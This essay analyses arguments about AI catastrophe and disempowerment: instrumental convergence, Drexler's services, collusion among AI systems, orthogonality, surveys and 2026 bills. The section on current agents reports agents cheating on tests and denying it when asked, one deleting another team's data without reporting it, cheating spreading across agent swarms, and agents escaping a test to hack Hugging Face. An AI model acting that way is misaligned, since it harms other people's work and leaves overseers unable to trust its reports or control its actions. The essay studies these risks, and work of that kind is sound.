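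Economic demand also gives little reason to expect AI with very long-term goals. Humans often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so there may not be much of a market for AI that plans that far ahead. Grace's example is a player in a timed chess game, who shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess-playing. Economic demand alone therefore makes the third row of the table likely, where agents run businesses for their owners. Those agents would be enough for gradual disempowerment. Ngo's argument and the classic case need the fourth row, so they depend on goals growing beyond what developers trained for.

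### Most possible goals

The classic case usually gets from agency to catastrophe through instrumental convergence. The argument is that most goals would give a highly effective system reason to seize resources, so developers will probably build one that seizes them.

Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that counting possible designs is a poor way to predict technology. Most possible cars have no steering wheel that the driver can reach, and of the more than a quadrillion ways to open or shut a plane's fifty windows, only one has them all shut. People still expect to fly with the windows shut, because engineers don't choose designs at random. Similarly, most of the preferences someone could have about the matter in a room would involve tearing everything in it apart, but people don't have those preferences. The prediction should depend on whether the process that produces a technology tends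 towards harmless versions of it.

Garfinkel thinks AI development probably does. He thinks gradual progress would reveal faults early, and he also argues that developers can't make a system useful without giving it roughly the right goals. Nobody would let an AI plan a city if its idea of a good city was obviously absurd. Better methods for specifying goals would have to come first, so they wouldn't lag behind capability. He acknowledges an "unhappy valley" in which those methods are good enough to make a system look sensible but not to make it safe, and nobody notices that it is unsafe.

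The main reply is that training selects for behaviour rather than goals, so a system can behave well in training and still have learned the wrong goal, as the shield collector did. Researchers at MIRI and elsewhere developed this idea under the name "mesa-optimisation", and its defenders compare it with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people use birth control and die for causes. Lempel objected that human goals still match reproduction fairly well. Garfinkel suggested that they differ because a chimpanzee can't form the idea of passing on its genes, so selection gave it simpler goals such as food and sex. An AI system might go through a similar stage and then, with enough varied training, converge on the goal its developers intended. He admitted that he didn't understand mesa-optimisation very well, and in 2020 the first rigorous paper on it was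 quite new.

Garfinkel's objection succeeds against arguments that only count possible goals, but it does less to show that development will produce the right ones. A buyer can see whether a car has a steering wheel, but developers mostly have to infer a system's goals from its behaviour, and two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every test will look the same.

Grace has a different objection to instrumental convergence. She uses her own wish for good romance as an example. Controlling the universe would no doubt help, but it is so difficult that the plan is laughable. Whether seizing power is worthwhile depends on the goal and on how hard it would be for the system in question.

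Instrumental convergence is much stronger for open-ended goals than for limited ones. Suppose a system gets 100 units of value from finishing a task, and ordinary methods succeed 95 per cent of the time. If a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, taking over the world first is better only if the takeover is more than 95 per cent likely to work. Now suppose another system wants as many paperclips as possible, and expects 95 units from ordinary methods but 10,000 if it controls the world. A takeover is then worth attempting if its chance of success is above about 1 per cent. The danger would be real even if only a few systems had open-ended goals, although people and the other systems might be able to contain them if none was far more capable than the rest.

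### Companies, empires and economies

All this treats the agent as a single machine, but people often describe groups as having goals too. People who draw lessons for AI from the European conquests have disagreed about whether "the Europeans" had a goal of conquest. In one sense they clearly did not, since Spain, Portugal and England were rivals and no council planned the conquests as a whole. Cortés left for Mexico against the orders of the Spanish governor of Cuba, who later sent soldiers to arrest him. But someone who assumed that Europeans were trying to expand would have predicted the next three centuries quite well.

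Ngo's "second species" argument doesn't require AI systems to share a plan, just as the Aztecs could lose without facing a united Europe. It is enough that many agents each want something that people currently have. The classic case requires either a single system or several that coordinate closely, as in Yudkowsky's broad use of "agency".

Companies are a harder case, because most of the basic argument for AI risk still seems to apply when Grace replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Large companies pursue goals and can do things far beyond the ability of any individual. Their goals differ from humanity's, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they seek power. They cause real problems, but few people think they will end human control of the future. Grace concludes that the argument proves too much. If companies are safe because they consist of people, or because they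 aren't clever or coherent enough, then the argument about AI should include those conditions and show that AI doesn't meet them.

Ngo's first premise partly answers Grace's comparison of AI to companies, because it concerns systems much more intelligent than any human. A company's thinking is done by people no more intelligent than its customers, competitors and regulators, and no company is more capable than the rest of society combined. Companies also depend on employees who can refuse an order, leak a document or resign, and AI could remove that protection, as it does in Critch's production web. So Grace's comparison is a good objection to an argument based only on superhuman ability and imperfect goals, but it also helps to explain why gradual disempowerment might be dangerous.

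The gradual disempowerment argument needs AI agents. AI can't replace managers and officials unless it can carry out long tasks with little supervision, which takes a good deal of agency on most of Ngo's spectra. But the AI systems don't need large aims of their own, because owners, companies and governments provide the aims. The argument therefore relies on the institutions that use AI for some of the agency.

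Some of the drift is also not the work of any institution. A company that automates to keep up with its rivals has a goal, and it may regret the overall result, but the economy as a whole has no plan and cannot change tactics when someone tries to stop it. This differs from the classic case, in which a government has to expect deception from a hidden AI conspirator. A government trying to curb competitive pressure has no such conspirator to contend with, but individual companies may still lobby against its laws or evade them, which is a more familiar political difficulty.

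### What current agents do

Recent tests of AI agents provide plenty of evidence of misbehaviour, much of it cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, studies "reward hacking", which is much the same as specification gaming. Efroni warns that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at detecting it, and therefore plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent has used one.

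In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker lists cheating under "loss of control" and gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8 per cent. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

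Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Reward Hacking in the Wild, a website that collects user complaints, lists 3,607 unverified incidents in *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*. An AI classifier labelled 43.4 per cent of them as overeagerness and 6.0 per cent as reward hacking. Only 24 reports, or 0.7 per cent, involved an agent modifying itself, which is closer to what the classic case describes.

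Cheating shows that a system's behaviour differs from what people wanted, so it supports Ngo's premise about misalignment, but it is not by itself evidence of long-term goals. An agent that tampers with a test may only be trying to pass that test, and the attempt ends when the task does. On Garfinkel's criteria, a goal may explain the behaviour well without being distant in time or reaching beyond the task. Training that rewards making a good impression could also lead the agent to falsely deny the tampering afterwards, without any larger plan.

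A system with long-term goals might cheat less, because it would be waiting until it had more to gain. Astra's cheating rate of 0.8 per cent is what we would expect from a well-behaved model, and there is no particular reason to suspect that it isn't one, but a low rate could not rule out the treacherous turn.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, studied 20,111 agents built on six leading models, and the results suggest that cheating requires little planning. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. On a fresh problem, 70 per cent of those agents cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen no earlier submissions. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the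 rest. If the agents were pursuing a firmly held aim, their cheating would not depend so much on what their neighbours did. Imitation is a simpler explanation, and it can lead a whole group into misbehaviour that no member planned.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports some people's more worrying conclusion that such a model may cause bigger trouble when more is at stake. There is some support for this in a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). It mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour. It also describes a July incident in which a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers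 to a cybersecurity evaluation.

The July incident is important because the agents broke into another company's computers for a goal as small as getting the answers to a test. That is instrumental convergence on a short timescale. It weakens the reassurance in Grace's chess example, since a system with a short-term goal can still do a lot of damage if a harmful method is quick. But keeping control of the world after the test would not have helped with that goal. Better evidence of long-term goals would be an agent that accepted a worse result on its present task to gain influence later, or that pursued the same unassigned aim across many unrelated jobs.

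## One general system or many narrow ones

An agent can pursue one aim across unrelated jobs only if it can do many kinds of job. The classic case assumes one such agent, with roughly human ability at a wide range of tasks, in a world where all other AI is weak or narrow. Ngo's looser premises require AI that is much more intelligent than humans, but they allow for a million such systems, some of which could be hopeless at tasks that have no bearing on power. If advanced AI turns out to be many systems, the classic picture is wrong, but Ngo's argument may still hold, depending partly on how much each system can do.

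### Smooth expansion

Garfinkel's main alternative to the "brain in a box" is smooth expansion, in which AI takes on more tasks each year and individual systems slowly broaden. He told Lempel and colleagues that generality is a matter of degree. Systems might also gradually plan further ahead and work more independently. AI as a whole would come to do things no person can do unaided, such as producing a convincing fake video.

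In this scenario, the first step of the classic case, a system with roughly human-level ability across the board, may never happen. Suppose human work consists of 100 tasks, and AI reaches the human level at ten more of them each year. When it reaches the last ten, it will have been better than people at the first ten for nine years. The first system that can do everything a person can do would therefore be far better than people at most of it. It would also arrive among many other very capable systems, some broad and some narrow.

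The second species argument doesn't need that step. Ngo's version depends on when AI overtakes people at the tasks they use to keep control, such as planning and persuasion. If those are among the first tasks at which AI overtakes them, people could lose control to systems that still can't do simple physical tasks like folding laundry. If they are among the last, people will have had years of experience with powerful AI by then. Smooth expansion makes a complete surprise less likely, but either outcome is still possible.

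### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, the engineer who argues that people can build advanced AI without dangerous goals, doubts that very general agents will have an important role. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposes a model called Comprehensive AI Services. Each service does a limited task, such as translating a document or designing an engine part, with limited resources. Together, the services could eventually do anything a general AI could do, although no single service could.

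Drexler's slides from the same month, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), condense the reasoning into a few steps. AI systems come from research and development. Research and development consists of tasks, and AI can automate tasks. Automating AI research therefore makes AI technology improve faster, which leads to services for every purpose, including developing new services.

This model allows for an intelligence explosion, but the improvement happens across a whole industry, without any machine rewriting itself. Better machine tools help engineers make better machine tools in much the same way. So a person can accept the rapid growth in the second step of the classic case and still reject the claim that it results in a single system.

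Drexler gives several reasons to expect specialised AI services rather than one general system. People value AI for what it does, and no particular job requires every ability. Specialisation has large advantages. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants and mechanical engineers, and would gain little by merging their daily work. Even a single AI model can learn to divide its labour. One translation system sent fragments of each sentence to a few small networks chosen from thousands, and during training these networks came to specialise in different features of language. Garfinkel, summarising Drexler for Lempel and colleagues, added that researchers have found it easier to build a separate system for each Atari game than a single system that plays them all well.

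A service may need broad knowledge. A translation system would work better with knowledge of history, chemistry and human psychology, but its job would still be to turn text in one language into text in another. Drexler therefore distinguishes a system's knowledge from its goal.

Drexler applies the same reasoning to curing cancer, the task that goes badly wrong in Russell's example. Real medical research involves developing techniques, running experiments, comparing proposals, allocating money and treating patients, and it has reviewers and regulators. He finds it hard to imagine developers handing all of this to one system as a single task. If different systems propose and assess experiments, a plan to induce tumours in everyone would have to get past the other systems and the people supervising them. This is a good reply to the example as Russell tells it, though it assumes the people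 in charge keep the reviewers.

A collection of services could still look like one general system to its users. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together, and each service as a tile covering a region. Each request goes to the nearest suitable service. If no service covers the task, a slower and more expensive service develops a new system for it.

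Drexler accepts that this world could be dangerous. Services could help criminals, or please people while harming them, and they might interact in ways that resemble a dangerous agent. They could also build a general agent, and he expects that someone will build one unless others actively prevent it. But the world would already have superhuman advice and security, so that agent would not have the overwhelming advantage that the classic case gives it.

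Drexler's model also challenges Ngo's second premise, because most services would not be agents with large-scale goals. It does much less to remove the danger of gradual disempowerment, because once AI services cover every task, employers and governments no longer need people's labour, even if each service is narrow.

### Tasks that do not divide

Ngo responded to Drexler in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). He agreed that services might replace people in most mentally difficult jobs well before any single system could do everything. For example, an AI might learn from court documents to do most of a lawyer's work without understanding the law as a lawyer does. But he thought Drexler's proposal faced a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

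One reason is that many tasks do not divide neatly. While writing his reply, Ngo had to keep revising an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. Developers could let training decide how to divide a task, which often works better than a division that people design, but then nobody may know what each part does. *Comments on CAIS* points out that if such parts counted as services, so would each lobe of the human brain, and a collection of services could then be as dangerous as a person.

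People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services needed similar faculties, it would be more efficient to build those once, in a system that could learn new tasks quickly. If the services remained separate, something would have to combine them. An overseer that could direct them towards any goal would need broad knowledge and long-term plans, so it might be the sort of agent Drexler hoped to avoid. He could answer that the overseer would itself consist of limited services, but then the disagreement would be about whether such an overseer could compete.

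### Whether AI would replace the chief executive

A similar disagreement arose over a draft of *AGI safety from first principles*. Ngo published readers' comments on the draft in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*. In one comment, the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave suggested that narrow systems that were good at training other systems might together match a general one by training a specialist for each new task. Ngo doubted that this would be enough to replace a chief executive.

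The chief executive's job is a hard case for Gleave's proposal. A narrow system can learn to recognise tumours from a million labelled scans. Running a particular company doesn't provide nearly as many examples, since each major decision may take years to play out and the next one will be different. A chief executive therefore has to apply what they have learned in other situations, which a narrow system cannot do. Gleave's systems might instead train on realistic simulations of companies, but a system trained on enough varied simulations would no longer be very narrow.

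Companies might instead keep a human chief executive and give them excellent AI advice. Drexler expects this, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. He accepts that competition will push people to hand over decisions where speed is critical, such as launching defensive missiles or trading shares in fractions of a second. But strategy usually allows time to think. American officials planned their country's nuclear strategy over decades, even though it provides for an immediate response to an attack.

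*Comments on CAIS* is less hopeful. It argues that once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, there is no commercial reason to keep the executive. The company may then merge its narrow systems into one and tell it to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it a more relevant threat than the others under discussion, but he disagreed about how strong the pressure would be. He is probably right that leaders will want to keep their authority, but a company can go bankrupt while its leader is still deliberating, and shareholders can replace a leader who is too slow.

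### Whether many general systems would collude

Even if general systems prove more useful than narrow ones, there might be many of them with different aims. They could check one another or join forces against people. Drexler argues that people can make collusion difficult. Collusion is hardest when there are many different systems, they cannot observe one another, each faces a single decision instead of dealing with the others repeatedly, and one defector can ruin the plan.

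He suggests that some systems should propose answers while others look for faults in them, each with no memory of earlier cases and only the information it needs. The number of systems matters much less than how different they are. Suppose ten critics examine a deceptive proposal, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that all ten miss the deception is 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent. If the critics are identical copies that always make the same choice, the chance is 70 per cent, the same as for one critic.

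AI systems with different aims could still strike a bargain. Suppose two systems each control 5 units of resources, while people control 90. A successful joint takeover would give each system 50 units, and a failed one would leave both with nothing. If people give 10 extra units to a system that exposes the plot, it ends up with 15, so plotting is the better choice only if the chance of success is above 30 per cent. If the plot needed ten systems and they shared all 100 units equally, each would get only 10, so exposing the plot would leave a system with more even if success were certain. Having many systems does help, as Drexler says, but only if a smaller group can't succeed without the others.

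Some defenders of the classic case reply that superintelligent systems would reason alike, and so could cooperate without communicating. Drexler answers that systems this clever would also realise that other systems were built differently and assigned to catch them. His argument is strongest for systems that only answer questions. Agents that share files, remember past work and send one another messages meet several of his conditions for collusion. The spread of cheating in Vaid's experiment also shows that such agents do not automatically police one another.

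If many systems colluded closely enough, they would be much like the classic case, as Good's remark about communicating machines implied. Ngo's argument doesn't require collusion, and checks between AI systems protect people only if some of those systems act in people's interests.

### Two meanings of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a different problem about generality. They reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk from two premises:

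1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it. They call this the singularity claim.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. This is the orthogonality thesis.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim is about general intelligence, the kind humans have. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

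Using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout does not seem to help. If both premises are about general intelligence, a superintelligent system should be able to reflect on its goals, as people do, and might give up a terrible one. If both are about instrumental intelligence, it is unclear why the system would be dangerous, since a superhuman chess program processes only what happens on the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to reason about the world outside the game and recognize, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can reason this broadly would not also recognize that some things matter more than winning.

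In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He accepts that a superintelligent system could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would need a standard for comparing that goal with others, and that its present goal supplies the standard. A system whose goal is to make paperclips would evaluate whether switching to preserving ecosystems would produce more paperclips. Usually it would not, so the system would keep its goal.

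Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first system changes its goal, and promise to maintain 10^17 paperclips if it does. The system would then agree to the change for the sake of paperclips. He also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from accepting it. People can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and their intelligence helps them reject the idea. Likewise, a system that cares only about winning at Go can consider whether killing everyone would be bad and conclude that, by its own standard, it would not be.

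Häggström acknowledges that this reasoning would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and anyone who knew them would act on them. All three claims are contested, and he is sceptical. He also notes that even if they were true, the correct morality might not favour human survival. Since nobody can be certain, he concludes that the possibility lowers the risk but does not remove it.

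Häggström's reply succeeds against the charge that the argument must use two meanings of "intelligence". A system can be skilled at achieving goals in many environments, including ones where people might switch it off, without being moved by ethics. Müller and Cannon accept that they may be mistaken and that the risk is worth investigating. But Häggström shows only that a capable system could keep a bad goal, not how likely developers are to give it one. Reflection could also work against people, because a system free to revise its goals might abandon good ones.

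Neither of Müller and Cannon's two premises mentions a sudden jump or a single system, so their version is closer to Ngo's argument than to the seven steps of the classic case. Their objection applies to both arguments. It does not show that Drexler's services would be safe, because moral reflection will not stop a system from doing harm if the system is too narrow to think about ethics.

### General models in specialised roles

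AI in 2026 doesn't match any of these predictions exactly. The leading systems are general-purpose models that can each translate, write software and plan research, but their abilities are uneven. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) described systems whose knowledge ranged from middle-school to graduate level depending on the subject. It predicted that AGI would arrive at no distinct moment, and that people might recognise it only in retrospect. The levels have risen since then but are still uneven. Fable 5.2 led the test of freelance projects in November, yet its work fell short of a professional's on more than half of them.

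Developers now also give large tasks to teams of agents, as Google did in the operating-system project that Kapoor and Narayanan discussed. The agents in a team can all be copies of one general-purpose model with different instructions.

Smooth expansion fits this record best. The version that fits especially well is the one Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues was perhaps the most likely, a hard-to-describe mixture of systems with different degrees of generality and agency. Drexler was right that large tasks would involve delegation and a division of labour, but he expected narrower components. Ngo's point about shared faculties explains why developers came to use general ones instead, since they can train one broad model and give it many different jobs. The result resembles a company whose employees have specialised jobs but could do many others.

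This weakens Drexler's case for safety, because giving a general system a narrow assignment does not narrow its abilities. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had only been asked to complete a cybersecurity test. A team of copies of one model also lacks the variety that makes critics useful. Mathematics has a better safeguard, because a program that checks formal proofs has narrow abilities and no stake in the result. Few other fields have such a reliable check.

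## What each argument asks people to do, and how people rate them

In the classic case, the goals of the first very capable AI system decide the outcome, so developers have to get them right beforehand. MacAskill's second claim, in the comments that Ngo published, includes the advice that people should make sure AI systems have the same goals as their designers. If control passes gradually to many systems, their goals still matter, but so do the laws, markets and public offices through which people deal with those systems.

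*Paths to singleton*, an essay on how a single decision-maker might come to dominate the world, makes a similar distinction. If one AI system makes all the decisions, giving it values compatible with human survival might be the only problem that matters. If power stays divided, it may be more important to set up institutions that give people and AI systems a lasting reason to cooperate.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use a simple model to show what such institutions could achieve. Suppose a superintelligent system is as likely to be aligned as misaligned. If there is only one, people have a 50 per cent chance of survival. If there are many, about half will be aligned, and these could bargain with the others to secure roughly half the world's resources for people. Most people would prefer half for certain to an even chance of everything or nothing. But the systems might fight instead of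 bargaining, and safety measures might make the aligned ones weaker. The advantage also disappears if the systems are all copies of one model and share its goals.

### Whether a slow transition is easier to steer

*Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow scenario in which AI reaches average human intelligence in 2070 and Einstein's level in 2120. During those fifty years, some people would still be more intelligent than the AI, and could use the time to retest its programming and build institutions for cooperation. On this view, there is little point in planning now, because the people of 2070 will have far more resources to plan with.

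MacAskill argued that a slow transition would pass through many generations of AI systems, making it hard to predict how people's early actions would affect the outcome. Suppose each generation helps to build the next and has a 98 per cent chance of passing on the values people intended. After fifty generations, the chance that those values have survived is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. If people correct half the errors, the chance rises to about 60 per cent. Careful work on the first generation may therefore achieve little unless later generations of people keep correcting mistakes.

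It is not clear whether a sudden or a slow transition would be easier to steer. In a sudden transition, whoever builds the decisive system could have enormous influence over the future, but they may have no warning that the moment has come and no chance to practise on anything similar. People in a slow transition know much more about the systems they are dealing with, but each decision they make matters less.

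A sudden transition would also leave most decisions to a few engineers and executives, while a slow one would give legislators, courts and voters time to act, though they might not act quickly enough. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Amodei writes that within four years, AI models went from struggling to write one usable line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

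### Accidents and stress tests

Most work on AI risk asks how humanity might be destroyed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask instead how it might survive, and match each possibility to a strategy:

- **Technical limits stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.** People need to do very little about extinction and can concentrate on lesser harms.
- **Humanity bans research into more powerful AI.** Supporters of a ban should be ready to use accidents to win one.
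- **Powerful AI systems have goals that let humanity live.** Alignment research helps, and so might treating the systems as partners with rights, which would give them less reason to fight.
- **People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.** This requires heavy investment in monitoring.

The strategy of seeking a ban conflicts with much ordinary safety work. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. Preventing an accident can therefore do unseen harm if the accident would have led to a ban. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means working to turn any accident that does happen into support for a ban, but they do not propose causing accidents.

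The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh thinks this strategy suits what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risks better than some accumulative ones. She compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual problems did not lead to stricter rules. Eventually reserves fell so low that a shock could spread through the whole system. If societies absorb AI failures in the same way while growing weaker, they may have no useful warning accident before they collapse.

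Vredenburgh therefore recommends monitoring the resilience of the whole system. Central banks use stress tests to estimate whether a bank could meet its obligations after a sudden shock. A similar test for AI might check whether a city's hospitals, power stations and payment systems could keep working for a week if their AI systems failed. She acknowledges that researchers still have to develop such tests for societies.

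Stress tests would measure the fragility that worries Kasirzadeh, but they could miss gradual disempowerment, because an economy that ran well without human help might pass every test. To detect gradual disempowerment, a government would need to know whether people could still make institutions respond to them. It could estimate, for instance, how much revenue it would lose if a quarter of its citizens stopped working. The two gradual dangers therefore call for different measurements, and some protections against one could worsen the other. For example, backup AI systems would make a power grid more resilient while making its human operators less necessary.

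Vredenburgh also doubts that politicians would ban powerful AI through foresight alone. The precautionary principle is, roughly, to avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm, but it doesn't specify how many decisions to assess together. Suppose a government forbids anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each new AI system adds an independent chance of 0.01 per cent. The government would approve every system, even though a thousand of them would carry a combined risk of about 10 per cent. Vredenburgh points out that the risk of a decisive catastrophe can also build up this way, since each slightly more advanced model may add only a little to the chance of a takeover.

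Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a serious political problem, but think that the principle, ideally applied, would still require a ban at some point. Each year of development makes society more dependent on AI and makes a later ban harder, so a careful government would include those effects when assessing that year's risk.

Job losses might provide the warning that a gradual danger otherwise lacks. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, two other critics of *AI Survival Stories*, suggest that unrest over rapid automation could lead to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such unrest, like that of the Luddites in the English textile industry, has usually only delayed new machines. A small exception is New Jersey, where a law inspired partly by worries about automation still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Unrest in one country also does little to change policy in another,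 and countries without a ban would expect to grow faster. This reply is discouraging for anyone worried about gradual disempowerment, because mass unemployment would be one of its most visible signs.

### Proposals in 2026

Recent proposals in the United States mostly address dangerous AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for laws to require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

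The waiting period is aimed at the feedback loop in the classic case, and it would have the most effect when progress was fastest. If a company needs six months to build each generation of AI and does no other useful work during a 60-day wait, each generation takes a third longer. If AI cut the building time to one month, the same wait would make each generation take three times as long. In practice, people and older models could keep working, so the effect would be smaller. Lawmakers would also have to decide how much help from AI triggers the rule. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from humans doing almost all the research to AI doing most of it.

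Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can examine its internal workings and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. These measures address misalignment, so they apply to Ngo's argument as well as to the classic case. They would not stop a government from replacing its officials with a model that passed every test.

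Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how far they go:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Approval at release helps against misuse and against misaligned systems that spread through the economy. By itself it would come too late for a system that escaped control while its makers were still testing it.
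- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could notice such a system earlier. It would make developers liable for harm their models do to others through unintended actions, and it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The last measure bears most directly on a sudden rise. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which is longer than a fast takeoff would last.
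- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which included independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk.

California, New York and Illinois already have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Incident reports are most useful if progress is gradual enough for people to learn from early failures, as Garfinkel expects. They are much less useful against gradual disempowerment, because there may be no incident to report when, for example, a company replaces its last human manager with a reliable AI system.

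A law against gradual disempowerment would have to regulate the institutions that use AI. It might keep people in the army and the courts, give citizens a share of AI profits that the government could not easily withdraw, or require a human official with the time and authority to overturn automated decisions. Such rules would apply to safe models as well as dangerous ones, and they would impose a continuing burden that an AI company's safety tests do not. Someone who accepted only the classic case would have little reason to accept that burden.

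The remedies overlap. Slowing AI development gives researchers more time to work on alignment and legislatures more time to protect people's influence. Aligned AI advisers might also help people notice that they were losing control. The difference matters most when limited money or political attention forces a government to choose between inspecting models and changing the institutions that use them.

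### What a survey of Americans found

In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested whether the arguments on AI Impacts' list persuade people. They surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Participants first estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". Each then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again. One of the eleven was a control, the claim that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

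The average initial estimate was 24 per cent and the median 11 per cent. In the main round, 20 per cent of participants raised their estimate after reading an argument, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent left it unchanged. The average rise was about 1.3 per cent. In the first round, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. Grace and Young think the results differed because the first round listed counterarguments under each argument.

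The "second species" and "competent non-aligned agents" arguments finished close together, below three others. The most effective arguments for raising estimates concerned human activity getting out of hand:

- "Human non-alignment" is the worry that AI will give some people enough power to create a future that most others would consider catastrophic.
- "Catastrophic tools" is the worry that AI will make other dangerous technologies arrive faster and reach more people.
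- "Loss of control via speed" is the worry that events will move too fast for people to make meaningful choices.

"Loss of control via inferiority" was also in the same group as "second species". As AI Impacts states it, AI will become much better than people at making decisions, so people will hand most decisions over and lose control of the future. Of the arguments listed, this one is closest to gradual disempowerment, and it doesn't require AI to be hostile. Participants therefore did not clearly separate a gradual handover from a takeover by agents with bad goals.

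The survey is weak evidence about any single argument. If Grace and Young divided the 500 people evenly, only about 45 read each argument, and 20 per cent of 45 is nine people. A few different answers could have changed the order. Participants rated the music argument third most compelling, although it gives no reason to expect a catastrophe. Some may have been rating whether a statement was true or well written. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero.

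The argument from expert opinion did worst, perhaps because it includes expert estimates that put the risk between 0.4 and 5 per cent. Someone who first put the risk at 24 per cent could reasonably find those figures reassuring.

### What researchers thought in 2021

In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey with a more precise question to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, 75 of whom replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among several explanations. One was the sudden takeover by a single system that Bostrom describes in *Superintelligence*. Two came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*: the slow pursuit of measurable goals and the takeover by influence-seeking systems. The remaining options were war, misuse and anything else.

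On average, the researchers considered the named scenarios about equally likely, but individuals disagreed a good deal. Strong opinions can average out. If five people each give 60 per cent to a different scenario and 10 per cent to each of the other four, every scenario averages 20 per cent.

These answers are now mainly of historical interest, since the researchers gave them more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. They show that by 2021 specialists took several scenarios seriously, including the sudden takeover. But the survey cannot show that the researchers considered the scenarios distinct, because it required them to divide the probability as if they were.

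### Why ratings cannot decide the question

Whether one argument is a special case of another depends on what their premises imply. The classic case is a special case of Ngo's argument, so people who rated it as more probable than Ngo's would be wrong, even if they were a large majority. Equal ratings would not make the two arguments identical either, because different arguments can be equally probable.

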